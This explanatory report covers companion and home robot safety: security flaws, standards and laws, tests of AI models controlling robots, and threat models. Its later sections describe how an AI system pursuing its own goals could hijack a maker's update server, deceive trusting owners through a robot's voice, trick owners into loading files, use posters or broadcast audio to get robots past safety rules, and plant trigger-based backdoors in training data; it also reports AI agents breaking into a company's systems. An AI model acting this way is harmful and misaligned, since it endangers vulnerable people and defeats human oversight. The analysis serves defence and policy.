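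Slow replies made several of these faults worse. UniPwn was still unfixed 146 days after the researchers first wrote to Unitree. AHA! published the update flaw without trying to notify Unitree first, citing the company's past hostility. The frustration is understandable, but owners bear the risk when a flaw becomes public before the maker knows of it. Laflamme's experience a few months later suggests that Unitree might have listened.

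Makers can repair server faults quickly once they decide to act. DJI took about two weeks from the date it says it found the problem, and its customers didn't have to do anything. A fault in the robots themselves remains until every owner installs new firmware, and an intruder who already has access to a robot may be able to block the installation.

Owners can do little about most of this. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that people with Unitree robots should use a separate Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth, but added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." A separate network protects the family's laptops from a compromised robot, but it wouldn't have helped against the DJI fault, where the stranger came in through DJI's server.

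## What do standards and laws require?

Owners can do little to secure a robot themselves, so its security depends largely on what the maker has to do before selling it. Laws set some of those duties, but most of the technical detail is in standards, which engineers, companies and test laboratories write in committees.

### How a voluntary document becomes hard to ignore

A maker that breaks a product law can face a fine or a sales ban. A standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding, but few companies feel free to ignore one. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, says that the market in effect enforces standards. A company has to get a certificate once customers or regulators want one.

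EU product law sets broad duties, such as making a machine stable enough for its use, and leaves most tests and figures to standards. When the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes "harmonised", and authorities then presume that a product built to it meets the legal duties it covers. A maker may choose a different design, but must then show by its own means that the design is good enough.

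The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard addresses. If a standard doesn't address emotional dependence, a robot can meet every clause and still leave an emotionally dependent owner worse off when it breaks.

### ISO 13482, for robots that help people

ISO 13482 is the closest fit for a companion robot that moves around a home. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), deals mainly with mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry one. A small humanoid that fetches glasses is a mobile servant robot, but a talking lamp that never leaves its table fits none of these types well.

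The standard excludes toys, medical devices and anything faster than 20 km/h (ISO, 2014). A furry robot seal could therefore fall outside it if the maker sells it either as a toy or as a treatment for dementia.

ISO is replacing this edition with *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which widens the scope to commercial as well as personal robots but still excludes industrial and medical ones. National standards bodies voted on a draft in late 2024, and in June 2026 the final draft was awaiting formal approval. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but this doesn't prove that the new edition has been published.

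The contents list of the 2024 ISO draft shows that, for most hazards, the draft starts with safe design, then covers safeguards and information for the user, and ends with ways to verify the result. It has sections on collisions, mental stress, autonomous decisions, people who fail to notice the robot, and cyber security. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *naSRPS EN ISO 13482:2025* (2025) links the draft to both the old and the new EU machinery law, but doesn't mark it as harmonised under either.

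### Is the revision missing the main problem?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that safety is not a fixed property of the robot. The robot changes what a person does, and the person's reaction changes what the robot perceives and does next.

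A robot can cause an injury without touching anyone or exceeding its speed limit. For example, a woman with a walking frame might meet a robot in her hallway and step back to let it pass. The robot detects a clear path and keeps coming, so she steps back again, catches her heel on a rug and falls. A test with a dummy would not reveal this danger, because a dummy doesn't step back.

Lee says that ISO 13482 mentions hazards of this kind, such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for them. He also asks whose way of walking counts as normal. Older people are often the main intended users of care robots, yet the working groups don't systematically include them. He worries that makers will build their assumptions into products before users and regulators can question them.

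Lee's criticism is stronger on some points than others. ISO can't enforce any of its standards, because fining companies and taking products off the shelves is a job for governments. Some test methods also exist. ISO (2020) published a technical report on testing robots under ISO 13482, though only as guidance, and the 2024 draft has a section on verifying autonomous decisions. But Lee's complaint is mostly about hazards that arise between a person and a robot, which ordinary machine tests cover poorly. He is most persuasive about the baseline. The contact limits for industrial arms came from tests on adults, so a committee that uses them for a care home is choosing those adults' pain as the standard, even if it doesn't say so.

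There are good reasons to leave numerical limits out of a general standard. When ISO wrote the 2014 edition, no complete and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed, so any number would have seemed better supported than it was. The standard also covers very different machines. An exoskeleton must press on its wearer's legs to work, while a robot seal does not need to press on anyone, so a single force limit would be too strict for the exoskeleton or too lax for the seal. A bad limit could also remain in the standard for a long time, because although ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, this revision comes more than twelve years after the first edition.

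These reasons support putting the limits in a separate document, but not omitting them. Once researchers have data on older people and children, ISO could start with a separate specification for home robots, as it did for industrial arms. In the meantime, a standard could require makers to publish the contact forces they measured and which groups of people they considered, so that a care home could at least compare two robots before buying one.

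### UL 3300, for robots that talk, teach and entertain

UL, an American safety organisation, has a standard that suits tabletop robots better. *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025) is for the United States and Canada, and covers robots that ordinary people can use without training.

UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* describes a standard that sorts robots into classes by height and mass, then sets speed limits and requirements for detecting and avoiding objects in each class. A heavier robot hits harder at the same speed, so it has to move more slowly. Arms and grippers must not trap anyone. The robot must also give visible and audible signals of its presence and path, and respond appropriately when a vulnerable person does something unexpected. Batteries have to meet separate fire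 and shock standards.

UL's robot standard excludes robots that treat people, steady them on their feet or move them, in hospitals, care facilities or homes. It also excludes a robot that its maker identifies as a toy and intends only for children's play. The maker's description therefore helps determine which rules apply. A talking bear sold as a "family companion" falls under the robot standard, but it would fall under toy standards if it were sold as a toy.

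Since 31 December 2025, the US workplace safety agency OSHA has recognised UL's testing company to certify robots to this standard, according to PolicyRisk's *UL LLC Levels Up* (2025). This may matter to care homes and schools, because they are also workplaces. It does not guarantee that a robot a family finds in a shop is certified.

### ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance

Neither ISO 13482 nor UL 3300 is specifically about robots that fall over when the power fails. ISO is writing a standard for such robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It will cover legged and other self-balancing robots in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It leaves out household robots, for which it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482, and robots whose travel a person controls entirely, for example by remote control.

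The standard was at the committee draft stage in June 2026. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it. They aimed to publish it around May 2028, a schedule she called fast for a standard.

Home humanoids will probably reach customers well before then. The revised ISO 13482 should give their makers some guidance, since the 2024 draft has sections on power failure and on instability while travelling, carrying loads and colliding. Makers could also borrow the industrial rules for a controlled stop, but the main assumption behind those rules, that the people around the robot are workers, doesn't hold in a home where a toddler may be playing at its feet.

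### The EU's duties, by date

EU law is more demanding than any of these standards, but its duties start at different times.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | Cyber security duties for internet-connected radio equipment |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act duty to report flaws under attack |
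| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act high-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act high-risk duties for AI in products such as toys |
| 1 August 2030 | New Toy Safety Regulation |

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the directive applies until 19 January 2027 and the regulation applies from the next day, so there is no period in which makers can choose between them.

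The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) has a section on "protection against corruption", meaning tampering with software and data or damaging them by accident. Connecting another device, even remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The maker must identify and protect the software that safety depends on, and the machine must keep evidence of changes to it. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by outsiders. A maker that sold a new humanoid with the UniPwn flaw in February 2027 would struggle to show that it had met this requirement.

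The regulation requires machines whose behaviour changes as they learn to stay within the task and space the maker has defined. According to a summary by the European Parliament, an outside body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour. This assessment probably isn't required for a tidying robot that adjusts its grip after dropping a block, since gripping a block isn't a safety function. It is required if the robot keeps retraining the network that stops it in front of a child. It's less clear whether the rule covers a network that the maker trains once and then freezes, because the network came from machine learning but no longer evolves.

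The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly every product that contains software and connects to a network or another device. Makers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and must provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation* says the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, but a maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw must already send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. This reporting duty would not have covered Unitree's long silence over UniPwn, because nobody knew of an attack, but the later duty to fix flaws without delay would have.

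### What the Omnibus changed

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, including risk management, human oversight and resistance to manipulation. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

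The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's high-risk regime. Without this change, makers of AI-enabled machines would have had to satisfy two laws for the same component, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Commission must instead write the Act's requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the requirements it must add, including quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The deadline is 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

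The change is reasonable because one set of duties is easier to follow than two. But for up to about eighteen months after January 2027, a home humanoid will have to meet the general machinery rules, including those on tampering, before the detailed requirements for its AI apply.

Toys and medical devices remain fully under the AI Act, according to the law firm Freshfields. The new Toy Safety Regulation will also require toymakers to consider risks to children's mental health, which is relevant to a toy bear that acts hurt when a child wants to stop playing. The regulation applies only from August 2030.

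### China, the United States and Britain

China regulates companionship itself through rules on human-like AI services that took effect in July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft would have required providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to help older users name an emergency contact. It would also have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives. The Hyodol doll, which has a grandchild persona, might well have broken that ban.

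That rule is blunt because it would protect a confused man from believing that his granddaughter lives in a doll, but would also take the doll from a woman who knows what it is and likes it anyway. Still, it deals directly with a harm that machinery law doesn't cover.

In the United States, the toy safety standard ASTM F963 is mandatory under federal law, and federal privacy law generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. A talking toy bear can comply with both and still tell a child where to find matches. California has gone further and, since January 2026, has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. The state defines these chatbots by their ability to keep up a human-like relationship,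 so putting one in a robot should not exempt it.

Britain's most useful rule for these robots, in force since April 2024, bans makers of connected consumer products from giving every unit the same default password. A robot dog with the Go1's factory password would be illegal to sell to British consumers today. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will provide updates. The law sets no minimum period for updates, so a maker can comply by promising them for only a short time.

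### A 3 kg talking robot, sold in the EU in 2027

Suppose a company sells a tabletop robot for older people who live alone. It weighs 3 kg and has Wi-Fi, a camera, a microphone and one small moving arm. It uses a language model on a server to chat with its owner, and it reminds her to take her pills. The company makes no medical claims about the robot.

It is unclear whether the Machinery Regulation applies to the robot. The robot has moving parts, but the regulation excludes household appliances and information technology equipment that already fall under the European Union's low-voltage or radio laws. The company could make a good case that its robot belongs in one of those groups. It would then have to meet the following rules instead.

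| Rule | What the company has to do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Radio Equipment Directive | Make the robot safe, and protect personal data and the network | The company itself if it fully follows harmonised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Deal with remaining risks to consumers, including from software that learns | The company |
| AI Act | Make sure people know they are talking to an AI | The company |
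| General Data Protection Regulation | Have a legal basis for recording people, including visitors | The company |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Report flaws under attack, and meet all security duties for robots placed on the market from 11 December 2027 | Mostly the company |
| ISO 13482 | Nothing, unless it chooses to follow the standard | A test laboratory, if the company pays one |

In most cases, no official sees the robot before it reaches its first owner. National authorities can later inspect it, demand documents or order a recall.

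Small changes to the product would alter this list. If the robot judged its owner's mood from her face or voice, the AI Act would class it as an emotion recognition system, and so as high-risk from 2 December 2027. The definition depends on biometric data, so a robot that judged her mood only from her words would not count. Cuatrecasas notes a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market, so a company has a reason to launch before that date. If the company advertised the robot as a treatment for depression, medical device law would apply.

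Timing also affects which security requirements apply. A robot that the company places on the EU market in June 2027 is exempt from most of the Cyber Resilience Act, but an identical one placed on the market in January 2028 has to meet all of it.

None of the rules in the table requires the company to show that the robot reduces loneliness, or to find out how people cope when they lose it. The Cyber Resilience Act requires security updates but doesn't require the company to keep the conversation server running, and a bankrupt company can't do either. The rules also don't require anyone to test the pill reminders with people who have dementia, although a wrong reminder from the robot could hurt the owner far more than its small arm could.

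### Must a robot withstand takeover by an AI?

None of the rules described here mentions that danger, but they largely don't need to. A stolen password works equally well for a person or a program, so a duty to keep intruders out covers both. After UniPwn, a maker could hardly claim that a Bluetooth takeover was unforeseeable. What is reasonably foreseeable will also change as AI systems get better at finding flaws, but the maker is the first to judge this, in its own risk assessment.

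The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has a section on protection against unauthorised use and another on a single command device for multiple robots. The second is in the part on user interfaces, so it more likely covers a shared remote control than a central AI planner in the cloud.

These security duties are much weaker against a command sent through the proper channel. If an AI system gained control of a maker's update server and signing key, it could send every robot in the fleet a valid update from an authorised sender. None of these rules requires the robots to refuse it. The Machinery Regulation comes closest, because it forbids changes to safety settings that could create a hazard, whether the machine or its operator makes them. It also requires a record of each new version of the safety software, kept for five years. Investigators could use that record to identify an update that removed a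 speed limit, but only after the robots had installed it.

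## Could one AI system run many robots it was not built for?

An attacker who controls a maker's update server can send new orders to every robot in the fleet, but an AI system would also need the skill to operate them. Since August 2025, researchers have tested for this skill in general-purpose AI models not designed for robotics. The best models can connect to an unfamiliar robot and write working software for it within minutes. They can also steer a robot slowly if the robot has its own software for walking or grasping. They mostly fail when they have to control the joints themselves.

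### From a team of four to a model on its own

The earliest of these experiments was *Project Fetch* (2025) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had one day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then with its own program, and finally without any human steering. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet and each other.

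The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the team without Claude finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed incorrect advice online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. After connecting, however, that team wrote its control program faster than the team with Claude.

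The team with Claude also had a near miss when it told its robot to walk at 1 m/s for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off just in time.

A comparison of two teams on one day can't precisely measure how much Claude helps. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably slowed them more than it would slow other people.

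Claude Opus 4.1, the model the teams used in the first phase, couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase less than a year later, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The model's times are averages of three trials.

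| Who did the work | Four tasks that both teams finished | Five tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not all finished | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 min 35 s | 12 min 7 s | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude, but it didn't get the robot to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball, then knocked the ball towards the start with too little control. People using the handheld controller had nudged the ball back to the start after some practice, so the robot was physically capable of the task. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball without human steering.

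Anthropic was testing its own product, so an independent repeat of the experiment would be valuable. The robot was a Unitree Go2, which people have written a lot about online, so a model might take longer with a rarer robot. The model also had a cable to the robot and a person's permission, so the experiment shows that it could operate the robot but not that it could break into one.

### Why the controls matter as much as the model

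*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from five companies on several robot bodies, mostly in simulation. It varied how much of the movement each model had to produce itself.

| How the model controls the robot | Simulated robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the force of each motor | Robot dog | Claude Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but couldn't stand it up |
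| Writes a control program | Robot dog | Several models kept it balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Sets forces, writes a program or trains a new movement network | Unitree G1 humanoid | No model ever got it up from the floor |
| Moves the gripper step by step | Robot arm in a kitchen | 0 to 5.5% of tasks completed, depending on the model |
| Approves or corrects the movements of a vision-language-action model | The same arm | Many more tasks completed, but fewer than the vision-language-action model managed alone |
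| Gives directions to a ready-made walking network | Robot dog | 54 points out of 100 for the best model on eleven navigation tasks |

The models are much too slow to balance a legged robot. Balancing takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while a model worked out its next command, so the balance results show only what a much faster model might do.

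Claude Mythos Preview completed 6% of a set of ten arm tasks by itself, and 32% with a small addition to the controls, a cursor that showed which object it was pointing at and how far away the object was. On three new tasks that the vision-language-action model failed, Mythos Preview could correct that model well enough to complete a significant share. Testing a language model alone can therefore understate what it could do inside a robot with good movement software.

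The researchers also tried a real Go2. No model got it all the way around an office hallway, usually because the model missed a turning or misjudged where the robot was. Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot charging at its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. Opus 4.6 detected a small bin but wrongly judged it to be out of the way, and the robot caught its leg in the bin and dragged it a couple of metres. An AI system that took over robots today would probably control them clumsily, but they could still hurt a toddler.

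### Writing a program or steering the robot

An AI system can write a robot's program in advance or steer the robot moment by moment. In a takeover, the system would have to write the program only once, and an attacker could copy it to every robot of the same type. Steering takes continuous work for each robot. If each robot needed one command every ten seconds, the model would have to produce 1,000 responses per second to steer 10,000 robots.

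Steering also leaves long gaps between commands. In the tests by Berman and colleagues, a model usually took 5 to 15 seconds to respond to one or two pictures, even without extended reasoning. A walking robot would therefore have to pause after each short move or use its own software to avoid obstacles.

General models are better at writing programs, though not yet reliable. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, researchers from Nvidia and several American universities tested twelve leading models, and none matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt. The gap narrowed when the models had more computing time and software that helped them work through a task. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) applied an agent framework made for software engineering, unchanged,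 to robot manipulation. The framework lets a model try something, examine the result and correct its approach, as it would when debugging code.

A robot already contains software for walking, turning and grasping, so an AI system could take it over without writing a walking controller from scratch or being fast enough to move each joint. Once it had access, it would need only the list of commands the robot accepts and a short program that uses them. Opus 4.7 produced that kind of program in minutes. Access is the harder requirement, but the faults in Unitree's and DJI's products show that it has sometimes been easy to get.

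### Any connected robot as a tool

Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, expects people to start deliberately connecting general AI models to robots they were not built for. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), he argues that an AI model can use a robot as a tool, as it already uses a calculator or a web browser. Most robots now run a model made for their particular body, so making a new type of robot more intelligent takes deliberate engineering. A general model in the cloud could instead operate a car, a factory arm or a home robot without hardware changes. The maker would only have to send an update that gives the model access to the robot's sensors and motors. Isola adds in a footnote that hackers might exploit the same connection.

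Some of the software for this already exists. Strands Agents' *Strands Robots* lets a programmer use the same line of code to connect an AI agent to a simulated or real robot, and each robot automatically joins a network with the others. A speaker at an AI Engineer conference (2026) described a package that supports more than 40 robots in eight categories. These tools are for people who want to connect their own robots, but they also reduce the work of adapting one AI system to many robots.

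Isola concedes that dedicated robot software still performs far better, and that delays and unreliability matter most where a mistake could hurt someone. His argument is more convincing about how quickly AI control could spread than about how well it would work. It doesn't apply to a robot without an internet connection, or to one whose motors can do little more than wag a tail.

The newest models seem to be better at controlling robot arms, but there is little published evidence. The start-up Robocurve claims in the launch post on its Y Combinator page that Claude Fable 5 completed simple tasks with real robot arms and sometimes outperformed a leading open vision-language-action model. The company promised to publish the full results later.

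For Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs asked 15 models to write software that would make a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. It split the job into five parts and compared the models' work on each with software that its own staff had written with AI help. In ten simulated runs, Fable 5 matched or beat the staff's software at least once on four parts, but its average was good enough on only three. It did worst at building a map from video. On the real drone, its software followed a person more closely than the staff's did, but mistook a wall for a doorway and flew the drone into it.

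Progress could come suddenly. The Substack writer ameliakmichael writes that general models might bypass the slow collection of robot training data, for example by building simulations realistic enough to train good movement networks. One reason for doubt, according to the same essay, is that coding agents have transformed other kinds of work but haven't yet dramatically sped up robotics. Robots may need more practice in the real world.

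### RAND's scenario and its four premises

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an attacker. The attacker could be a hostile state, an organised group, a lone criminal or an AI system pursuing its own goals. In the worst case, the attacker would exploit a fault common to many robots and give them instructions that they would carry out intelligently on their own.

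Vermeer and colleagues' main example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots and drones would carry explosives to oil and gas tanks while driverless vehicles blocked the roads so that emergency services couldn't get through. Home robots play a smaller part in the paper, mainly as a way to intimidate or assault a chosen person. They present these attacks as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are. They think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings.

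| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| There are many robots | Millions are in use if the count includes cars, drones and household machines | Only about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024, and few are in homes |
| Many share a fault | Unitree, DJI and Energize Lab each had faults that exposed many robots at once | Each fault affected one maker, and makers can repair a server quickly |
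| Their bodies are capable | NEO can lift 68 kg, and robot dogs can cross rough ground | Most home robots have no arms, and humanoid hands are poor |
| A capable AI can run them | Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog in minutes | No model tested could take a real one around an office hallway |

The evidence is strongest for shared faults, because researchers have demonstrated them repeatedly. But the "millions of robots" come from many makers, so an attacker would need a separate way into each maker's fleet, or a fault in a component that all the makers use.

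The premise about AI, which covers both breaking into computers and operating robots, is changing fastest. The evaluation group METR reported that AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Vermeer and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, though they acknowledge that experts disagree about when it will arrive. A lesser attack wouldn't require AI at all, because a simple program that sends every robot in a fleet forward at full speed could injure people.

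They worry most about robots that can move around, handle objects well and run a powerful AI on board. If Isola is right, the AI may not need to be on board, because a model in the cloud could control the robot. Such a robot would depend on its connection, so a family could cut off the remote AI by unplugging the router, but a program the attacker had already stored on the robot would keep running.

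### Bad bodies or bad brains?

A robot can be "one software update away" from being dangerous only if its software is what keeps it from being dangerous now. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether software is the limit. They discuss self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks an AI would need this self-sufficiency to cause human extinction through its own actions. She thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

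Cotra thinks today's humanoids are of little use mainly because their AI is poor. If so, a better model could make thousands of existing robots much more capable almost immediately. Lee emphasizes the limits of the robots' bodies more. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and no current humanoid comes close. He also imagines a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He expects getting from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots to take 10 to 20 years.

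Experiments in which a person controls the robot help separate the two explanations. People could nudge the beach ball home with the same robot dog that Opus 4.7 had failed to do it with, which supports Cotra's view. But NEO took more than a minute to get a bottle from the fridge even when a person controlled it, so a perfect AI in that body might still be slow. With better software, existing robots could probably do much more in tasks that involve walking and pushing, but skilled work with the hands also requires better hardware.

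Lee's doubts about batteries and repairs are a better argument against AI becoming self-sufficient than against an attack using robots. A robot that breaks down every week can't run a mine for years, but an attacker may need it for only ten minutes, and Sprout's battery lasts more than three hours. Robots' clumsy hands are a better objection to an attack, because a robot that struggles with a bottle will also struggle with a weapon or a door key.

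Few homes have humanoids, which is another good reason to doubt that a large attack is near. Cost will slow their spread. Anthropic and Andon Labs link to an Anthropic index that rates today's robots as able to do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of them. This protection is temporary, since prices may fall, and it doesn't cover the vacuum cleaners and desk robots that people already own.

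### Would a powerful AI bother with home robots?

An AI system that can seize a fleet of robots can probably also break into phones, bank accounts and company networks, which are far more numerous and often more useful. It could also get people to do physical work. Cotra describes an AI that directs workers using earpieces and head-mounted cameras. Lee agrees this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people cost-effectively, although he hopes people would refuse. Cotra adds that if an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of helpers, it might find enough people to coerce or recruit.

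Household robots therefore look like a poor choice for an attacker who wants large-scale destruction. The argument is weaker for someone who wants to watch, frighten or deceive a particular family, since the robot is already in the room. The people who shouted slurs through Ecovacs vacuums, for example, chose the robots even though they had a computer and easier targets.

A small companion robot would give such an attacker a camera, a microphone and a voice that people in the home trust, but little physical strength. The camera can show who is at home, and a robot that moves can follow them. Fable 5 was already good at recognising and following a person, and failed mainly at mapping the rooms. Many home robots make their own maps, which an attacker could use instead.

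The robot's microphone and stored conversations can reveal what its owner fears and whom she trusts. An AI system could use the robot's voice to tell her that her daughter has cancelled a visit, or to ask her to open the door to a technician. She would then do a physical task that the robot can't. A three-year-old might also do as the robot asks.

The speed limits that make language models bad at balancing matter little in conversation. Berman and colleagues found that most text-only responses took 2 to 8 seconds without extended reasoning, which is slow for a chat but tolerable. Conversation also takes up little of a model's time. If people used Energize Lab's 68,000 robots as much as New Yorkers use ElliQ, for 23 minutes a day, an attacker would have to keep up an average of

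68,000 × 23 / 1,440 ≈ 1,090 conversations at once

The number would be higher in the daytime, but a large AI service handles many more users than that.

A phone also has a camera, a microphone and a speaker, and nearly everyone has one. The robot adds a place in the home and a relationship with its owner. Someone with dementia who never answers unknown callers may still listen to a doll that calls her "grandma", though it is less certain that she would obey it. The Tokyo trial and the ElliQ survey measured loneliness, not whether people follow a robot's bad advice. Researchers could test this safely by having a robot give harmless wrong instructions, such as asking its owner to put the milk in a cupboard, and comparing how people respond when a phone makes the same request.

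## Can a companion robot be made immune to control by a central AI?

A robot with weak motors can still lie to a person who trusts it, so limiting its strength is only part of the protection. The maker also has to keep a central AI from controlling the robot. This is easier because a small companion robot can do much of its job without a network. Complete immunity is a stronger claim, and it has to be defined before anyone can test it.

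### Immune to whom, through what, and for how long?

A robot is immune to an attacker through certain channels and for a certain time if nothing the attacker sends through those channels during that time can make it do more than an ordinary user could. For example, from the day it leaves the factory until someone plugs something into it, a desk robot with no radio is immune to an AI system on a distant server. It isn't immune to an AI system that helped train its language model a year earlier, or to one that pays a burglar to open the case.

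A companion robot may stay in a home for ten years. If someone finds a way to forge today's digital signatures in that time, a robot whose software nobody can replace will accept the forgeries.

A robot that takes its plans from a shared cloud model is already under central control, with its owner's consent, so it makes no sense to call it immune to that control. The owner can still ask for the control to be safe.

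Preventing control also differs from limiting what control could do:

expected harm = chance that someone takes control × harm the robot could then do

A better password check makes a takeover less likely, but only through the channel that the password protects. Weaker motors reduce the physical harm an attacker can do through any channel, including ones nobody has thought of, so physical limits are the more dependable protection against injury. They don't limit the harm a robot can do through speech, so protection against that harm has to come mainly from preventing takeovers.

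### Seven ways in

| Channel | Best defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commands over a network | No network hardware | Every other channel in this table |
| Software updates | Signatures from several independent organisations, and a button press on the robot | A harmful update that the signers approve |
| The model's training | Known training data, independent tests and physical limits | Behaviour that no test triggers |
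| Nearby radio | No radio chips, including in bought-in parts | An accessory with a radio that someone plugs in later |
| What the robot sees and hears | A short list of tasks, and a touch before each order | Bad choices within the list |
| Other robots | No radio, and a locked cover over ports and buttons | Another robot that talks to it |
| The owner | Updates that the owner can't approve alone | An owner who follows bad advice |

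To close the network channel, the maker has to leave out the Wi-Fi hardware, because an intruder with root access can turn Wi-Fi back on if it is only switched off in a menu. The Next Web gives underwater robots as an extreme example of working without a live connection. They have practically none below the surface, so they detect and track objects on board and consult a large cloud model only through data they pass on later. A companion robot that needs a cloud model can at least restrict the answers it accepts. If it accepts only 40 task names, a hijacked server can choose the wrong task but can't give it a new program.

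Research on cars shows that attackers can take over a machine in many ways without touching it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage replaced all the software in a car in 2011 by four different remote routes. One was a virus on a repair shop's diagnostic computer, which infected cars when mechanics plugged them in. Another was a song that played normally on a PC but took over the car through a fault in its CD player. A cable connection is therefore no safer than the computer at the other end, and a file that seems harmless can carry an attack.

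Kohno and Savage also got in through Bluetooth and could try eight or nine PINs a minute. At that rate, trying every four-digit PIN would take about 20 hours. A robot that stands beside a neighbour's wall for years gives an attacker much longer than that, so leaving out the radio is better than relying on a PIN.

This channel is harder to close because the robot needs its camera and microphone. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research lab for the safety of robots and other physical AI, point to real-world trials in which text on posters and bags got robots to bypass their safety rules, in varied light and from different distances and angles. A television advert could also play the same spoken sentence to every robot in a country at once, reaching them all as a network would. Requiring someone to hold the robot's hand while giving an order would block most of these attacks,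 but a woman with dementia may well be holding its hand while the television is on.

Another robot can attack a companion robot by radio, as a worm spreading between Unitree robots would, but it might also attack physically. A home humanoid that can open a door can press the update button on a desk robot. Alt and colleagues warn that a robot with physical access to its own hardware could remove its safeguards, so a robot shouldn't be able to reach its own update button with its arm either.

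An attacker can also trick the owner into opening a closed channel. An AI system could phone her, claim that the battery is faulty, and ask her to plug in a memory stick and hold down the button. If the robot checks signatures, it will reject the attacker's file. If it doesn't, and one owner in 50 does as the caller asks, the attacker takes control of 200 robots out of 10,000. No technical measure stops the caller from persuading her to carry the robot into her bedroom, where it can overhear more.

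### A robot with no network can still carry a central AI's plan

Makers usually use larger language models to develop one small enough for a desk robot. A large model might write practice conversations, grade the small model's answers or program the training software. An AI system with its own aims could secretly add a few thousand training examples in which the robot behaves normally until it hears a certain phrase or reaches a certain date. The small model would learn this behavior, which engineers call a backdoor, and keep it even after the maker removed the network hardware.

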